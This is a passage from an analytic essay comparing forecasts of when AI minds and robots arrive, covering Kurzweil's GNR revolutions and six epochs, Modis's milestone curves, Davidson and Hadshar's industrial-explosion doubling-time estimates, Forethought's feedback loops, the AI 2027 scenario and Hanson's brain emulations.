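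The law also can't show whether machines will take over physical work before, during or after they take over thinking. It rests on a succession of computing methods that do the same job, so the curves for vacuum tubes and transistors overlap while one replaces the other. Because robots and minds do different jobs, Kurzweil needed a separate argument about how different technologies help one another.

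### Genetics, nanotechnology and robotics

Kurzweil (2005) makes that argument in a chapter of *The Singularity Is Near* titled "GNR: Three Overlapping Revolutions". G stands for genetics, the reprogramming of living cells to prevent disease and ageing. N stands for nanotechnology, the rebuilding of bodies, brains and everything else molecule by molecule, and R stands for robotics.

A year later, in *Reinventing humanity*, Kurzweil (2006) gave a date for each revolution. Biotechnologists were already learning to switch genes off by destroying the messenger molecules that carry a gene's instructions, and he expected the full effects of the genetic revolution by 2020. The full effects of nanotechnology would come about a decade later, though its most important breakthroughs would arrive around 2025. The robotics revolution would follow in 2029.

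The delays make sense because the fields start with different tools. Genetic engineers can use the machinery already inside cells, but nanotechnologists have to make their own. Kurzweil estimated that the working parts of machines were shrinking to about a quarter of their length every decade, which would bring most electronic and many mechanical parts below 100 nanometres by the 2020s. Nanotechnologists also need small structures that can assemble other small structures, which nobody had in 2006. He expected AI to draw on detailed models of the human brain, and he didn't expect good ones until the mid-2020s.

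Kurzweil expected the genetics revolution to come first but to be limited by biology. He cited Moravec's remark that people with perfected DNA would still be "second-class robots", because evolution built them out of proteins and engineers can use better materials. He expected nanotechnology to overcome that limit.

Kurzweil treated the order of nanotechnology and strong AI as a chicken-and-egg problem. Strong AI, meaning machines that match and then exceed human thought, could solve the remaining design problems in nanotechnology. But nanotechnology could supply the computers that strong AI would run on, and microscopic robots could travel through a brain and scan it closely enough for engineers to copy how it works. He concluded that progress in each would speed up the other.

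The best reason to expect an overlap is that each technology may depend on the other. If machine minds need hardware that only nanotechnology can supply, and nanotechnology needs designs that only machine minds can work out, engineers can't complete either one first. They have to advance each field gradually, using progress in the other, so both mature at about the same time. The same reasoning applies to ordinary robots if better AI leads to better factories and better factories produce better computers.

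The argument is much weaker if the help is useful but not necessary, because one field can then get far ahead of the other. Developers trained large language models such as GPT-4 on text, using conventional chips and no nanobot scans of brains.

### Why "robotics" mostly means AI

Kurzweil's use of the word "robotics" makes his forecast look more like Moravec's than it is. In *Transcendent Man*, a documentary about him, he says that the R stands for robotics but really refers to artificial intelligence. In the 2006 essay, he says he isn't mainly thinking of humanoid machines "that take up physical space". His robotics revolution is therefore closer to Moravec's age of mind than to the age of robots.

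In Kurzweil's forecast, nanotechnology does most of the physical work. He expected that in the 2020s, manufacturing devices would make almost any product from cheap raw materials and information. That would be an age of robots in the sense used here, because machines would do most physical work, though they would be too small to see.

Translated this way, Kurzweil's dates of 2025 and 2029 put physical machinery four years before minds. Moravec had the same order but put decades between them. Kurzweil gave neither revolution an end date, so the two overlap from 2029 for as long as both last. Part of his disagreement with Moravec therefore comes from Moravec's claim that robots give way to something else.

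### The six epochs

Kurzweil placed the three revolutions in a much longer history. He divided the past and future of the universe into six epochs, according to what carries information in each.

| Epoch | What carries the information | Relation to the epoch before |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Physics and chemistry | Atoms and molecules | None before it |
| 2. Biology | DNA | Builds on it, since DNA is a molecule |
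| 3. Brains | Patterns of neurons | Builds on it, since DNA guides the growth of brains |
| 4. Technology | Designs for hardware and software | Builds on it, since people need brains (and thumbs) to make tools |
| 5. Merger of technology and human intelligence | Brains joined to computers | Builds on it by combining the third and fourth |
| 6. The universe wakes up | Matter and energy in general | Builds on it, but replaces the earlier form of whatever matter it converts |

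Kurzweil called the pattern in the right-hand column indirection. In *Kurzweil's Law*, Kurzweil (2004) wrote that evolution created humans, humans created technology, and humans now use technology to create more of it. No epoch in the table has ended, since chemistry continues inside every cell and the engineers who create technology are themselves made of cells.

Only the sixth epoch involves anything like replacement. In it, intelligence spreads out from Earth and reorganises matter to compute as well as physics allows. This is very close to Moravec's picture of robots vanishing into thinking matter. But Moravec's frontier belongs to Exes that have given up being human, while Kurzweil insisted that the intelligence filling the universe would still belong to human civilisation.

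The table supports overlap in a weak sense, since every epoch depends on the earlier ones continuing. But it has no separate row for the age of robots. Steam engines, robot arms and chess programs all belong to the fourth epoch, so a reader can accept all six epochs without knowing whether a robot will clean a kitchen before a computer proves a theorem.

### The merger

The fifth epoch depends on a physical connection between brains and computers. In the 2006 essay, Kurzweil predicts that around 2030 billions of nanobots will enter the brain through its blood vessels and communicate with its neurons. They would add fast artificial connections to the brain's 100 trillion slow ones, and link it to other brains and to AI programs. By 2024 he was describing extra layers of virtual neurons in the cloud, connected to the upper levels of the neocortex, the outer part of the brain that he associates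 with abstract thought.

After that, the machine part of a person's mind comes to dominate because it keeps improving, while the biological part remains at a fixed capacity. Suppose the machine part starts in 2030 at one per cent of the biological part's capacity and doubles every year. It overtakes the biological part in 2037 and has more than 300 times its capacity by 2045.

Nanobots in the brain make the robot age hard to separate from the mind age. A nanobot is a robot that does physical work, carrying signals and blocking or triggering neurons, but that work is also part of someone's thinking. The machines also can't be counted as a population separate from people. If a person merged with machines designs a bridge, an economist can't easily credit the design to a human or to a machine. Kurzweil would reject the choice, since he wrote that future machines "will be human, even if they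 are not biological".

Even so, the merger obscures who does the work more than what kind of work it is. Somebody or something still has to mine ore, run power stations and make the nanobots. One could still date the two ages by comparing the share of energy used to move matter with the share used for computing.

The merger also has to happen in time. Kurzweil expects AI to reach human level in 2029, but he doesn't expect people to complete their merger with it until 2045. Between those dates, AI developers can improve their programs on computers, while anyone improving a brain implant has to put it into a brain and wait for the results. If the programs improve much faster than the implants, there will be an age of mind in which people take no part. Kurzweil replies that AI will become an extension of ourselves instead of a competitor, but that is a forecast about implants and needs its own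 evidence. In 2006 he warned that superintelligence "by its nature cannot be controlled".

### What has happened to the dates

Kurzweil predicted in 1999 that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. His other main date, 2045, is for the Singularity, his name for a period of change so fast that unenhanced people couldn't follow it. He repeated both long-held dates in *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), where he said that humanity was still in the fourth epoch and that passing the Turing test would bring the fifth.

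| Forecast | 2005–2006 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Human-level AI | 2029 | 2029 |
| Powerful nanotechnology | About 2025 | Maturing during the 2030s |
| Doubling time of computing power per dollar | About one year | About 16 months |
| Singularity | About 2045 | About 2045 |

The forecasts in the middle rows have changed. Nobody built a general-purpose molecular factory by 2025, and in Kurzweil's 2024 book nanotechnology matures alongside AI that is already improving itself. If that is right, strong AI (minds) will come slightly before full nanotechnology (physical machinery). This reverses the order he gave in 2006, when the gap was also small, but he does not draw attention to the change.

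The slower doubling matters for the law itself because Kurzweil's model had the growth rate rising, and by his own figures it fell. He reported that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing as it had 18 years earlier, in 2005. Doubling every year would have given about 260,000 times as much. The shortfall equals only four or five years of yearly doubling, so it doesn't ruin his forecast.

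In 2024 Kurzweil told Science Friday that AI would probably pass the Turing test before 2029, but that he was keeping 2045 as his date for the Singularity. If human-level AI speeds up everything else, its earlier arrival should bring an earlier Singularity. Keeping the 2045 date makes more sense if connecting brains to computers is the slow part, because the date of the merger would then depend more on medicine and nanotechnology than on AI.

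Kurzweil repeated his 2029 forecast for human-level AI in a 2025 interview on the *Intelligent Machines* show, as TWiT's *Beyond AGI* reports. According to TeamDay's *Ray Kurzweil 2029 AGI Prediction*, he responded to Elon Musk's forecast of 2026 by saying that many systems would resemble general intelligence that year, but that people might not be convinced until 2027 or 2028. In January 2026, he said that human-level AI has to perform like an expert in thousands of fields and combine insights from them, while the Singularity requires people themselves to become a thousand times more intelligent by merging with AI.

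In *The Singularity has been postponed* (October 2026), Quiggin reposted his 2005 review of Kurzweil and joked that superhuman AI, like fusion power, is 20 years away. The joke doesn't fit Kurzweil very well, because the predicted date for fusion power notoriously keeps moving back, while his date for human-level AI hasn't changed and is now three years away.

### Modis and the milestones

Kurzweil's evidence for acceleration before computers is a series of charts of major events, from the origin of life to the World Wide Web. On each chart, the gaps between events shrink toward the present. He expected readers to suspect him of picking events to suit the curve, so he combined fifteen lists made by other people, and the trend remained.

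Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecaster, supplied one of the charts. He had grouped the events on thirteen lists into 28 milestones, beginning with the Big Bang and ending with the internet and the sequencing of the human genome. Modis (2024), in *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, explains how he turned these into a measure of complexity. He defined a milestone's importance as the complexity it added multiplied by the length of the quiet period that followed. He then assumed that all the milestones were equally important, which gives

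added complexity = constant ÷ time until the next milestone

By this measure, complexity rises whenever milestones come closer together. The milestone that includes the transistor and nuclear energy has the same importance as the origin of life, but it adds far more complexity because the next milestone came about 45 years later instead of nearly two billion. Combining many lists removes one author's quirks, but not a bias that all the authors share. They all lived recently and had good records of recent events, so they may have included too many recent milestones. Kurzweil's defence addresses the suspicion that he rigged the list, but not this shared bias.

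Modis fitted an exponential curve and a logistic (S-shaped) curve to the same milestones. Both fit the past about equally well, except that the exponential overshoots the latest point, but their forecasts differ greatly. The exponential keeps rising, while the logistic has its midpoint around 1990, which implies that change should now slow down.

| Milestone | Exponential forecast | Logistic forecast |
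|---|---|---|
| 29 | 2009 | 2033 |
| 30 | 2015 | 2078 |
| 31 | 2018 | 2146 |
| 32 | 2020 | 2270 |
| 33 | 2021 | 2515 |

Modis looked for the five milestones that the exponential trend predicted and found none comparable with nuclear energy, DNA or the internet. He expected the next milestone around 2033, perhaps a cluster of achievements in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering.

Kurzweil could fairly object that the exponential in the table isn't his forecast. Its gaps shrink by about half each time, so it would put infinitely many milestones before about 2022, and he has always said that growth rates stay finite. But his own rule is not much easier to satisfy. He said that 14 years separated the personal computer and the Web, and that such gaps halve every decade. If the gap was 14 years in 1990 and shrank smoothly at that rate, there should have been about eight comparable shifts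 by 2021. One can argue that smartphones, gene editing and deep learning qualify, but it would be hard to list eight.

The logistic curve has problems too. An exponential and the lower half of an S-curve look almost identical, and Modis acknowledged that the data departed from a pure exponential only after the 23rd milestone, around the fall of Rome. So the forecast that change has peaked depends on the last few points. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, give the example of a 2005 forecast in which Modis fitted an S-curve to internet use and expected it to level off at about 72 per cent of people. Use in the United States has since passed 90 per cent, though Modis had offered his figure only as a rough one.

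According to Fisher and Severini, Kurzweil replied to Modis that the two disagree only about when the S-curves level off. This is partly right, since Kurzweil also expects growth to end once computing has used up the available matter. But it matters greatly whether the curves level off in the 1990s or in two hundred years. If Modis is right, the merger and the thinking universe may never arrive, and the two ages would overlap only as far as ordinary technology makes them.

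A more general charge is that Kurzweil leaves out technologies that don't fit. *Review of Kurzweil, The Singularity Is Near*, a post on the forum LessWrong, raised this suspicion, and somebody replied that the complaint was of little use without examples. Fisher and Severini supply some, citing economists' findings that growth has slowed in agricultural productivity and cancer research, and that the productivity of research in general may be halving about every 13 years. Kurzweil's model stops giving exponential growth under these conditions, because each improvement takes more knowledge than the last. Greater spending can hide the problem for a while, and AI that does research could reverse it.

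### Succession as destiny

Fisher and Severini, who study politics at Georgetown University, make a broader complaint. They accept that one technology often follows another, but object to Kurzweil extending the pattern back to the Big Bang and forward to a conscious universe. In their reading, he turns an observation about computer hardware into the purpose of history. They classify him as a "strong transformationalist", someone who thinks radical change is certain and not just likely.

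Much in Kurzweil supports this, including his claim that the spread of intelligence is the universe's "ultimate destiny". His six epochs also show the weakness of reading history backwards from its supposed goal, because they include only the steps that led to computers and so make history seem to lead there. Most life never developed a brain, and bacteria have done very well without one.

Kurzweil left room for failure. In 2005 he wrote that the Singularity would also increase people's power to act on their destructive impulses, so its full story "has not yet been written". In 2024 he went further and said that survival was in question if people handled the risks badly. These qualifications are sensible, but they fit poorly with his claims about the destiny of the universe.

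Fisher and Severini also found an earlier law of this kind, the "Law of Acceleration" that the historian Henry Adams proposed for technology in 1904 after noticing that coal extraction kept doubling. Adams later extended the law to thought. He predicted that progress would approach a vertical line by 2025 at the latest. Coal was a reasonable measure of industrial power in his day, much as computing per dollar was in Kurzweil's, but it was a poor guide to how people would use their minds 120 years later.

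This weakens the claim that the merger has to come next, but it doesn't refute the idea that nanotechnology and AI help each other. People can check that idea field by field without taking any view on the purpose of the universe.

Fisher and Severini suggest a different reason why advanced AI might become inevitable. If enough powerful companies and governments believe that it is coming and that whoever gets it first will win, they will do everything they can to build it. This competition doesn't have to advance all of Kurzweil's revolutions together. If the money goes mainly into AI, machine minds could arrive well before the machinery for physical work.

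## The view that machine minds come first and robots follow

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, an Oxford research institute that studies the consequences of advanced AI, also expect machine minds to come first, but for technical reasons. *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) starts from the intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI improves AI. They expect its physical counterpart, the industrial explosion of robots and factories, to start later and run more slowly at first. They published the argument as a rough research note to get feedback.

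Moravec considered reasoning only a tiny part of a mind, but Davidson and Hadshar's account doesn't require a whole mind. In their view, a program that can do AI research is enough to start the process that leads to robots.

### Why thinking would come first

Davidson and Hadshar think cognitive tasks are easier to automate than physical ones partly because they are less varied, especially in AI research. An AI system that could do only the work of an AI company's technical staff would be enough for an intelligence explosion, but an industrial explosion needs machines that can mine, weld, drive, lay cables and repair one another.

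Office work also leaves a record in documents and meeting notes, which show how people did a task, and employers could record workers' screens too. Nobody has a comparable record of what a mechanic's hands do inside an engine. According to the Stanford Emerging Technology Review (2026), robots need detailed data on touch, precise motion and contact with their surroundings, and collecting it on a large scale is slow and expensive.

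Purely virtual work also avoids the practical problems of handling physical objects. A program that fails a test wastes a few seconds of computing, whereas a robot that drops a gearbox may ruin it.

These reasons are convincing for AI research but less so for thinking in general. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) notes that AI companies can generate all the data they need on their own work, but that chip researchers often pass on their knowledge through apprenticeship. Chip research also needs physical experiments. Moving identical boxes around a warehouse is a much narrower job, and a robot that does it may well be easier to build than an AI that can do chip research. So the argument supports the claim that AI research will be automated first, but not that all mental work will be automated before all manual work.

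### Why robots would spread more slowly

AI technology is improving faster than robot technology. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the computing power of AI chips per dollar doubles about every two years and the efficiency of AI algorithms doubles every year or less. Together these give one and a half doublings a year, or one every eight months. They think robot technology doubles in efficiency every one to four years.

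The range for robots is wide because the evidence is thin. It comes from Goldman Sachs, which forecast that robot costs would fall by 15 to 20 per cent a year and later estimated that they had recently fallen by 40 per cent a year. At the faster rate, robots are not so far behind. But these figures measure price, and a lower price doesn't make a robot more skilled.

Copying gives AI a more reliable advantage. A company that has spent months training a powerful AI system can then run millions of copies at once, whereas building millions of humanoid robots would take years even with a perfect design, and the company might have to build the factories first.

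But the copies can only run at once because the chips already exist, and the factories that made them took years to build. Some robots would have the same head start. One reader of the forum version of *The Industrial Explosion* replied that Tesla already has a large fleet of cars on the road, limited by the quality of its AI rather than by its size. Drones are similar. Where suitable machines already exist, better AI could turn them into robots almost as quickly as it spreads through data centres.

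### AI that directs human workers

Davidson and Hadshar divide the industrial explosion into three stages. In the first, AI does the thinking and people do the physical work. Workers carry phones with cameras and microphones, and AI advises them as they work. It also uses the recordings to redesign whole factories and to coordinate many people on complicated projects. This stage needs no new robots, so it could start soon after AI becomes capable enough.

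They estimate that it would raise physical output about tenfold, and suggest in the summary of *The Industrial Explosion* that this could happen within a few years.

| Source of the gain | Increase | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Workers catch up with the best workers | About 2× | In mostly manual jobs, someone three standard deviations above average produces 1.6 to 1.9 times as much as the average worker |
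| Firms catch up with the best firms | About 3× | Firms two standard deviations above average are 1.7 to 3.7 times as productive |
| Office workers move into manual jobs | About 2× | The authors' judgement |

The product is 12, which they round down to 10. Even 10 is probably too high. Some firms are more productive because they employ better workers, so the top two rows partly double-count. People who move from offices to factories also need tools, and a workshop with 20 lathes doesn't make twice as much with 40 workers as with 20. As another forum reader noted, manual workers already far outnumber knowledge workers worldwide, so there aren't enough knowledge workers to double the manual workforce. If better management gave only a 1.5-fold gain and the extra workers gave none, the total gain would be threefold.

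The estimate could also be too low. David Manheim objected that it assumes workers' output follows a bell curve, when the best workers may be many times better than average. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and the economy, replied that studies usually do find a bell curve, except in elite knowledge jobs.

In Moravec's forecast, robots take over physical work and people retire. In this view, machines take over mental work, and the people who used to do it move to manual jobs. Davidson and Hadshar say that wages for manual work might rise, though a large influx of new workers makes this less certain. If this stage lasted for decades, there would be an age of mind without an age of robots during that time.

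### Autonomous factories and nanotechnology

People can only work so efficiently, so in the second stage robots gradually replace them. Davidson and Hadshar expect people to keep the tasks where they have the greatest advantage, until robots are better at everything. Many of the early robots may be humanoid because most existing equipment is built for human hands, but later ones needn't be.

At that point the machines can reproduce, but only as a group. A single robot can't build another, just as a single worker can't build a car from ore. One factory makes motors, another makes the machines that wind the motors, and others make steel and chips. The industrial explosion starts when this whole network can expand without human labour.

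The third stage is nanotechnology, in which very small machines build a very wide range of structures. Small things such as bacteria reproduce faster than large ones, partly because they have more surface area per unit of mass through which to take in material. In 2006, Kurzweil predicted that powerful nanotechnology would arrive a few years before human-level AI. Davidson and Hadshar put it last, after AI and ordinary robots.

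Several forum readers doubted that there would be much of a stage with large robots. One suspected that a superintelligence could develop nanotechnology in a single laboratory within days, and would want large robots only if they sped up that work. Davidson and Hadshar allow for something like this, saying that growth could be faster if AI developed advanced nanotechnology early. The age of robots, in the ordinary sense of machines people can see, might then hardly happen. But this is a guess about what a superintelligence could do with very little equipment, and nobody has shown that a few days in one laboratory would be enough.

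### Doubling time from factory output

Davidson and Hadshar measure the speed of the second stage by the robot doubling time, the time it takes for the number of robots, or of physical machines more generally, to double. The latest doubling of the world's robots took six years. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* estimates that in 2025 annual production of humanoids was doubling every six months, but from a base of only about 16,000, while production of robot arms was doubling every eight years.

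These figures mostly depend on how many robots customers want and can use. Davidson and Hadshar estimated in two ways how fast robots could multiply if AI supplied unlimited cheap thinking while physical technology stayed as it is.

One method treats manufacturing as a single giant factory that makes more factories:

doubling time = value of the factory's capital ÷ value it adds each year

(A table in their note inverts this fraction, but their worked examples use it correctly.) A factory worth $1 billion that adds $0.5 billion a year would take two years to produce its own value.

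For the United States in 2022, they give $2.6 billion of value added and $5.4 billion of capital, which would be a very small manufacturing sector. The figures should be in trillions. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Gross Domestic Product* series has value added of $2.668 trillion for that year. CEIC's *United States NIPA 2023*, which reproduces the Bureau's capital figures, has $5.464 trillion. The mistake cancels out, because both numbers are wrong by the same factor:

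5.464 ÷ 2.668 = 2.05 years

Much of that capital makes food, drugs and other things of little use to a robot. Manufacturers of durable goods, which include machinery, vehicles and electronics, are a better comparison. They had $2.654 trillion of capital and added $1.400 trillion of value, according to *Gross domestic product (GDP) by industry, value added, in current dollars* (Economic Report of the President, 2025). Dividing capital by value added gives 1.9 years, so the choice of industries makes little difference.

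The assumption about when new machines start work matters more. Dividing capital by output assumes that none of them starts until the whole second set is finished. If each machine starts as soon as it is built, growth compounds and the doubling time falls to 2.05 years × ln 2, or about 1.4 years. But some of the output has to replace machines that wear out, which lengthens the doubling time.

The capital total also doesn't match what robots would have to rebuild. By the definition in the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Industry Fixed Assets*, it can include software and even songs. But it leaves out the mines and power stations that supply the factories.

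Davidson and Hadshar estimate that labour makes up very roughly half of the cost of producing capital. Manufacturing pay was $1.024 trillion in 2022, or 38 per cent of value added, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Wages and salaries* series, which excludes pensions and other benefits. If robots cost as much to run as these workers cost to employ, only $1.644 trillion a year would be left for new capital, and the doubling would take 3.3 years. Davidson and Hadshar expect robots to be cheaper than that, and think that the robots' ability to work day and night would more than make up for their cost.

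They cut the doubling time from two years to one by assuming that superhuman management would make factories two to four times as productive. Multiplying their estimates for better workers and better firms would give a factor of six, but they thought that was too much to expect when new factories take time to build. The official statistics support a doubling time of about two years, so the reduction to one year depends on a judgement about AI.

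### Doubling time from a humanoid's earnings

For the other estimate, Davidson and Hadshar imagine that humanoid robots with human physical skills drop from the sky tomorrow. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot could work three times as many hours and, with AI directing it, do twice as much in each:

$40,000 × 3 × 2 = $240,000 a year

If the robot costs $100,000 to produce, it pays for a replacement in five months (100,000 ÷ 240,000 of a year). At the $30,000 to $150,000 that they give for current humanoids, this takes between six weeks and seven and a half months.

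They think this is too fast, because the $100,000 includes only a small part of the cost of a factory. A manufacturer might spread that cost over ten years of production. If the robots are to double in one year, they have to pay for a whole new set of factories in that year, so the factory's part of the price rises tenfold. Let f be the factory's share of the original $100,000, and T the doubling time in years. The robot breaks even when

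240,000 × T = 100,000 × [(1 − f) + f × 10 ÷ T]

If the factory accounts for none of the price (f = 0), T is five months. If it accounts for a fifth, T is 1.1 years. Even if it accounts for all of the price, T is only two years. This fits Davidson and Hadshar's revised range of one to two years, which they halve because they assume that half the cost of building a robot today goes to human thinking. They put less weight on this method than on the other.

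The wage is the weakest number in it. A robot could bring in $240,000 a year while robots are rare, but a few hundred million of them would push down the price of manual work. One forum reader also complained that the note neglects energy and raw materials, whose prices would soar as soon as robot factories needed them in bulk. Davidson and Hadshar answer that shortages have never capped economic growth, because people found substitutes, used less or got better at mining. That is a fair reading of the record, but those economies grew by a few per cent a year, so it doesn't show whether mines could keep up with orders that doubled every year.

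The two methods agree on about a year, but they are not fully independent, because both reach that figure only after an adjustment for cheap machine thinking. Davidson and Hadshar are also more cautious at the end of their discussion than in their main text, putting the initial doubling time at "a few years". Solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have all doubled in number about every two years when demand was high. This is decent evidence for a doubling time of two years, and one year is possible if AI runs factories as well as Davidson and Hadshar hope.

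### How much faster the robots could get

Robots also get cheaper as manufacturers build more of them. Davidson and Hadshar reason that if robots become twice as easy to make, the growth rate doubles. Based on figures for other industries, they expect this to take between 1 and 5 doublings of the number of robots. The figure is 3 doublings for the economy as a whole and 1 to 2.5 for hardware industries. The only figure for robots themselves is 1, from the investment firm ARK Invest, which gives no raw data.

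Suppose the doubling time starts at one year and halves after every three doublings. The first three doublings take three years, the next three take 18 months, and the three after that take nine months. The total approaches six years but never reaches it, no matter how many doublings follow. If the doubling time halved after every doubling, the limit would be two years, and if it halved after every five, the limit would be ten.

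Davidson and Hadshar think energy would eventually limit this growth. If 5 per cent of the sunlight that reaches the Earth powered humanoids using 100 watts each, the planet could support 10^14 of them. That is 30 doublings from the 100,000 or so that manufacturers had built by 2025. If the doubling time halved after every three doublings, it would by then be about nine hours, and if it halved after every five, about six days. If it halved after every doubling, it would be a small fraction of a second, which is a good reason not to extend learning curves that far. They also warn that the calculation covers only robots. If factories or power lines get cheaper more slowly than robots do, they would slow the growth in robots.

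Davidson and Hadshar draw a more believable figure from biology. Fruit flies can double in number within days and rats in about six weeks, so they take days or weeks as an upper bound on the speed of robot doubling. A forum reader objected that this is a lower bound, since a good designer should be able to beat evolution. The reader is right that a fast animal doesn't prove that nothing faster is possible. But the comparison with flies is generous to robots, because a fly makes only more flies, from food that other living things have produced, while the robots have to reproduce mines, power stations and chip factories.

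Another reader suggested a limit based on solar power. The stock of panels can't double on its own energy until each panel has collected as much energy as it takes to make another, and with current panels this wait could limit the speed of growth. Someone replied that plants such as duckweed collect and reinvest solar energy much faster, so physics allows a shorter wait. Both are right, but the limit could still apply early on, because an industrial explosion would begin with something like today's panels, whatever its robots later invented.

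### Robots that build chip factories

So far the order has been machine minds first, then robots. But AI runs on chips, and robots could build chip factories. The Forethought article on intelligence explosions distinguishes three feedback loops through which AI could improve itself. It measures progress in effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better software.

| Loop | Work that machines take over | Main delay | Chance that the loop alone accelerates | Possible growth in effective compute |
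|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | AI research | About three months to train a new model | About 50% | 10^12 times |
| Chip technology | Chip research and design | Many months to adapt factories and make a stock of chips | About 65% | 10^6 times |
| Chip production | Mining, building and running chip factories | Years to build a factory | About 80% | 10^5 times, using energy on Earth |

Forethought expects the loops to start in this order, with the earlier ones still running when the later ones begin. In the last loop, robots build chip factories, the chips train better AI, and the AI designs better robots, so machine thought and robots depend equally on each other.

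The loop in which robots build more robots is the slowest but also the most dependable. A loop accelerates if doubling its inputs more than doubles its output. For software, the central estimate is that each doubling of research effort gives 1.2 doublings of output, but the range runs from 0.4 to 3.6, so progress could fade. The reasoning for robots is simpler. Twice as many robots can build twice as many new ones, as long as materials hold out, and any improvement in their design makes output more than double. In the January 2026 podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill also hold that the case for recursive self-improvement is stronger in physical industry than in software.

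Todd thinks the intelligence explosion would fail without robots. *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* describes a hypothetical world in which everybody already has a hundred PhDs checking every small decision. One more chip then earns less than it costs, so companies stop buying chips. For additional thinking to be worth more, it has to be able to act on something. Davidson and Hadshar make the related point that some science can't speed up until somebody builds more laboratories and equipment.

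How much robots matter depends on how far software improvements alone can advance AI. Forethought describes three scenarios. In the "rapid" scenario, better software multiplies effective compute at least a millionfold within months, and the resulting AI shortens the delays in making chips. In the "bumpy" scenario, software stalls after about a thousandfold gain, and the physical feedback loops start slowly some time later. In the "gradual" scenario, better software and chip designs are not enough, and AI progress accelerates only once machines are also building the chip factories.

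The gradual scenario is surprisingly close to Moravec's forecast. AI good enough to control robots comes first, but AI far beyond human ability arrives only after a long industrial expansion. If "mind" means superhuman AI, this scenario follows Moravec's order of robots before minds, which the same institute reversed elsewhere.

### Scenarios with dates

A few writers have dated the sequence. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen) describes a scenario in which AI is improving itself by June 2027 and a superhuman AI researcher arrives that September. In one of its two endings, AI transforms the economy in 2028, and by 2029 people have realised that they are obsolete and only a few human industries still trade with the robot economy. The robots therefore follow the minds by a year or two. One reader of the forum version of *The Industrial Explosion* guessed that Davidson and Hadshar expected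 events to unfold two to four times more slowly.

The dates make the scenario's assumptions precise enough to check, but they aren't evidence that machine minds will come before robots. According to the scenario's website, one of its authors correctly predicted restrictions on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million in an earlier scenario, written in 2021. The successes the website lists all concern AI and its chips, so they give little reason to trust the dates for robots.

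Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* explains which assumption produces the short gap. Sceptics expect a shortage of computing power to slow AI, and regulation and the time needed to build factories to slow automation. If both bottlenecks are serious, AI gets a little smarter, automates a little more of the economy, including some chip factories, and uses the new chips to get a little smarter again. This cycle takes decades, and neither minds nor robots clearly come first. *AI 2027* removes the bottleneck on AI by assuming that smarter researchers get more out of the same computers, so machine minds advance much faster than robots.

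*A 2032 Takeoff Story*, another scenario, has household robots between 2028 and 2030 that are about as reliable and widespread as Waymo's driverless taxis were in 2025. These robots would be in use on a small scale before the takeoff. Todd also thinks it quite likely that AI will improve more slowly after 2028 and that the software loop will start in the 2030s, when more robots are already in place. The intelligence explosion could therefore lead to the age of robots and still begin in a world that already has plenty of them.

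Forethought's *Which type of transformative AI will come first?*, a later article, treats the order as something people might be able to change. It compares three paths. On the first, AI has modest effects until a sudden intelligence explosion. On the second, AI speeds up many industries and makes large numbers of people redundant before an intelligence explosion begins. On the third, AI first changes how people find information and make decisions. The article lists advanced robots in factories and homes among the changes that might have an early effect.

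Its authors suggest that the order depends on several things, including investment, public resistance and how long a technology takes to spread. A government that subsidised robots and restricted AI research could make robots arrive sooner. The technical reasons for expecting minds first would still be true, but they would describe only what happens if nobody interferes. The authors are more confident that the order matters than they are about what it is, and they add in a note that such changes often happen in parallel.

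### Whether a later start rules out an overlap

Davidson and Hadshar argue that the industrial explosion will start after the intelligence explosion does, but they expect the two to overlap. They think the industrial explosion will produce new energy supplies and chips that feed the intelligence explosion.

The bumpy scenario does allow for a gap between the two explosions. In an invented example, AI software improves explosively from 2030 to 2032 and then stalls, and robots begin to multiply in 2036. But the AI systems of 2032 are still doing most of the thinking in 2036, when they start directing the robots. The ages can overlap even if the explosions don't, because an explosion is a period of fast growth, while an age lasts for as long as the machines keep doing the work.

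The ages themselves would overlap unless thinking machines lost their importance before robots took over physical work. Nothing in the argument suggests this would happen, because AI runs production at every stage of the industrial explosion. A robot boom might make physical industry the larger part of the economy for a time, but it would also increase the demand for machine thought.

The reversal also applies only to programs in data centres, not to the conversion of matter that Moravec called the age of mind, which would still require robots first. By Forethought's figures, robots that went on to build chips in space and captured all of the Sun's energy could multiply effective compute by another factor of a billion.

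## The view that copied human minds would run the robot economy

Most of the forecasts so far depend on someone designing a machine that thinks. Robin Hanson expected people to copy the human brain instead.

Making a brain emulation, or em, takes three steps. Technicians scan one person's brain finely enough to record the type of every cell and its connections. Neuroscientists supply a model of each type of cell, which computes how the cell changes and what signals it sends in response to the signals it receives. A computer then runs a model of every scanned cell, connected as in the scan. If the scan and the models are good enough, the em behaves as the original person would and needs only a real or simulated body to work.

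An em also keeps the person's skill at seeing and handling things. Moravec's paradox then matters much less, because people can copy the brain's ability to recognise a cup without understanding how it works. With the right training, an em can draft a contract or, given a suitable body, mend a pipe. If ems arrive before other AI reaches human level, copied human minds will run the robots, and the age of robots and the age of mind will coincide.

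### Why Hanson expected copies before AI

In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) compared copying a brain with moving old software to a new computer. A programmer can study the old program and write a new one that does the same job, which is roughly what AI researchers try to do with the mind. A programmer who understands the language the old program was written in can also move it to the new computer without understanding how the program works. For a brain, this means understanding single cells or small groups of them without knowing how they together produce a mind.

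He argued that a good enough model of these small units must exist, because physics works locally and brains tolerate small disturbances, though he granted that such a model might be hard to find. This is a good reason to think copying is possible, but it doesn't show that copying will come first.

Hanson expected emulation to arrive before human-level AI because AI was progressing slowly. In a talk with the same title as his 2016 book, he said he had asked researchers with at least 20 years in AI how much of the distance to human ability their field had covered in that time. They typically answered 5 to 10 per cent, with no noticeable acceleration. At that rate, covering the whole distance would take 200 to 400 years. He thought emulation would take roughly a century, even if it required modelling the brain's structure in great detail.

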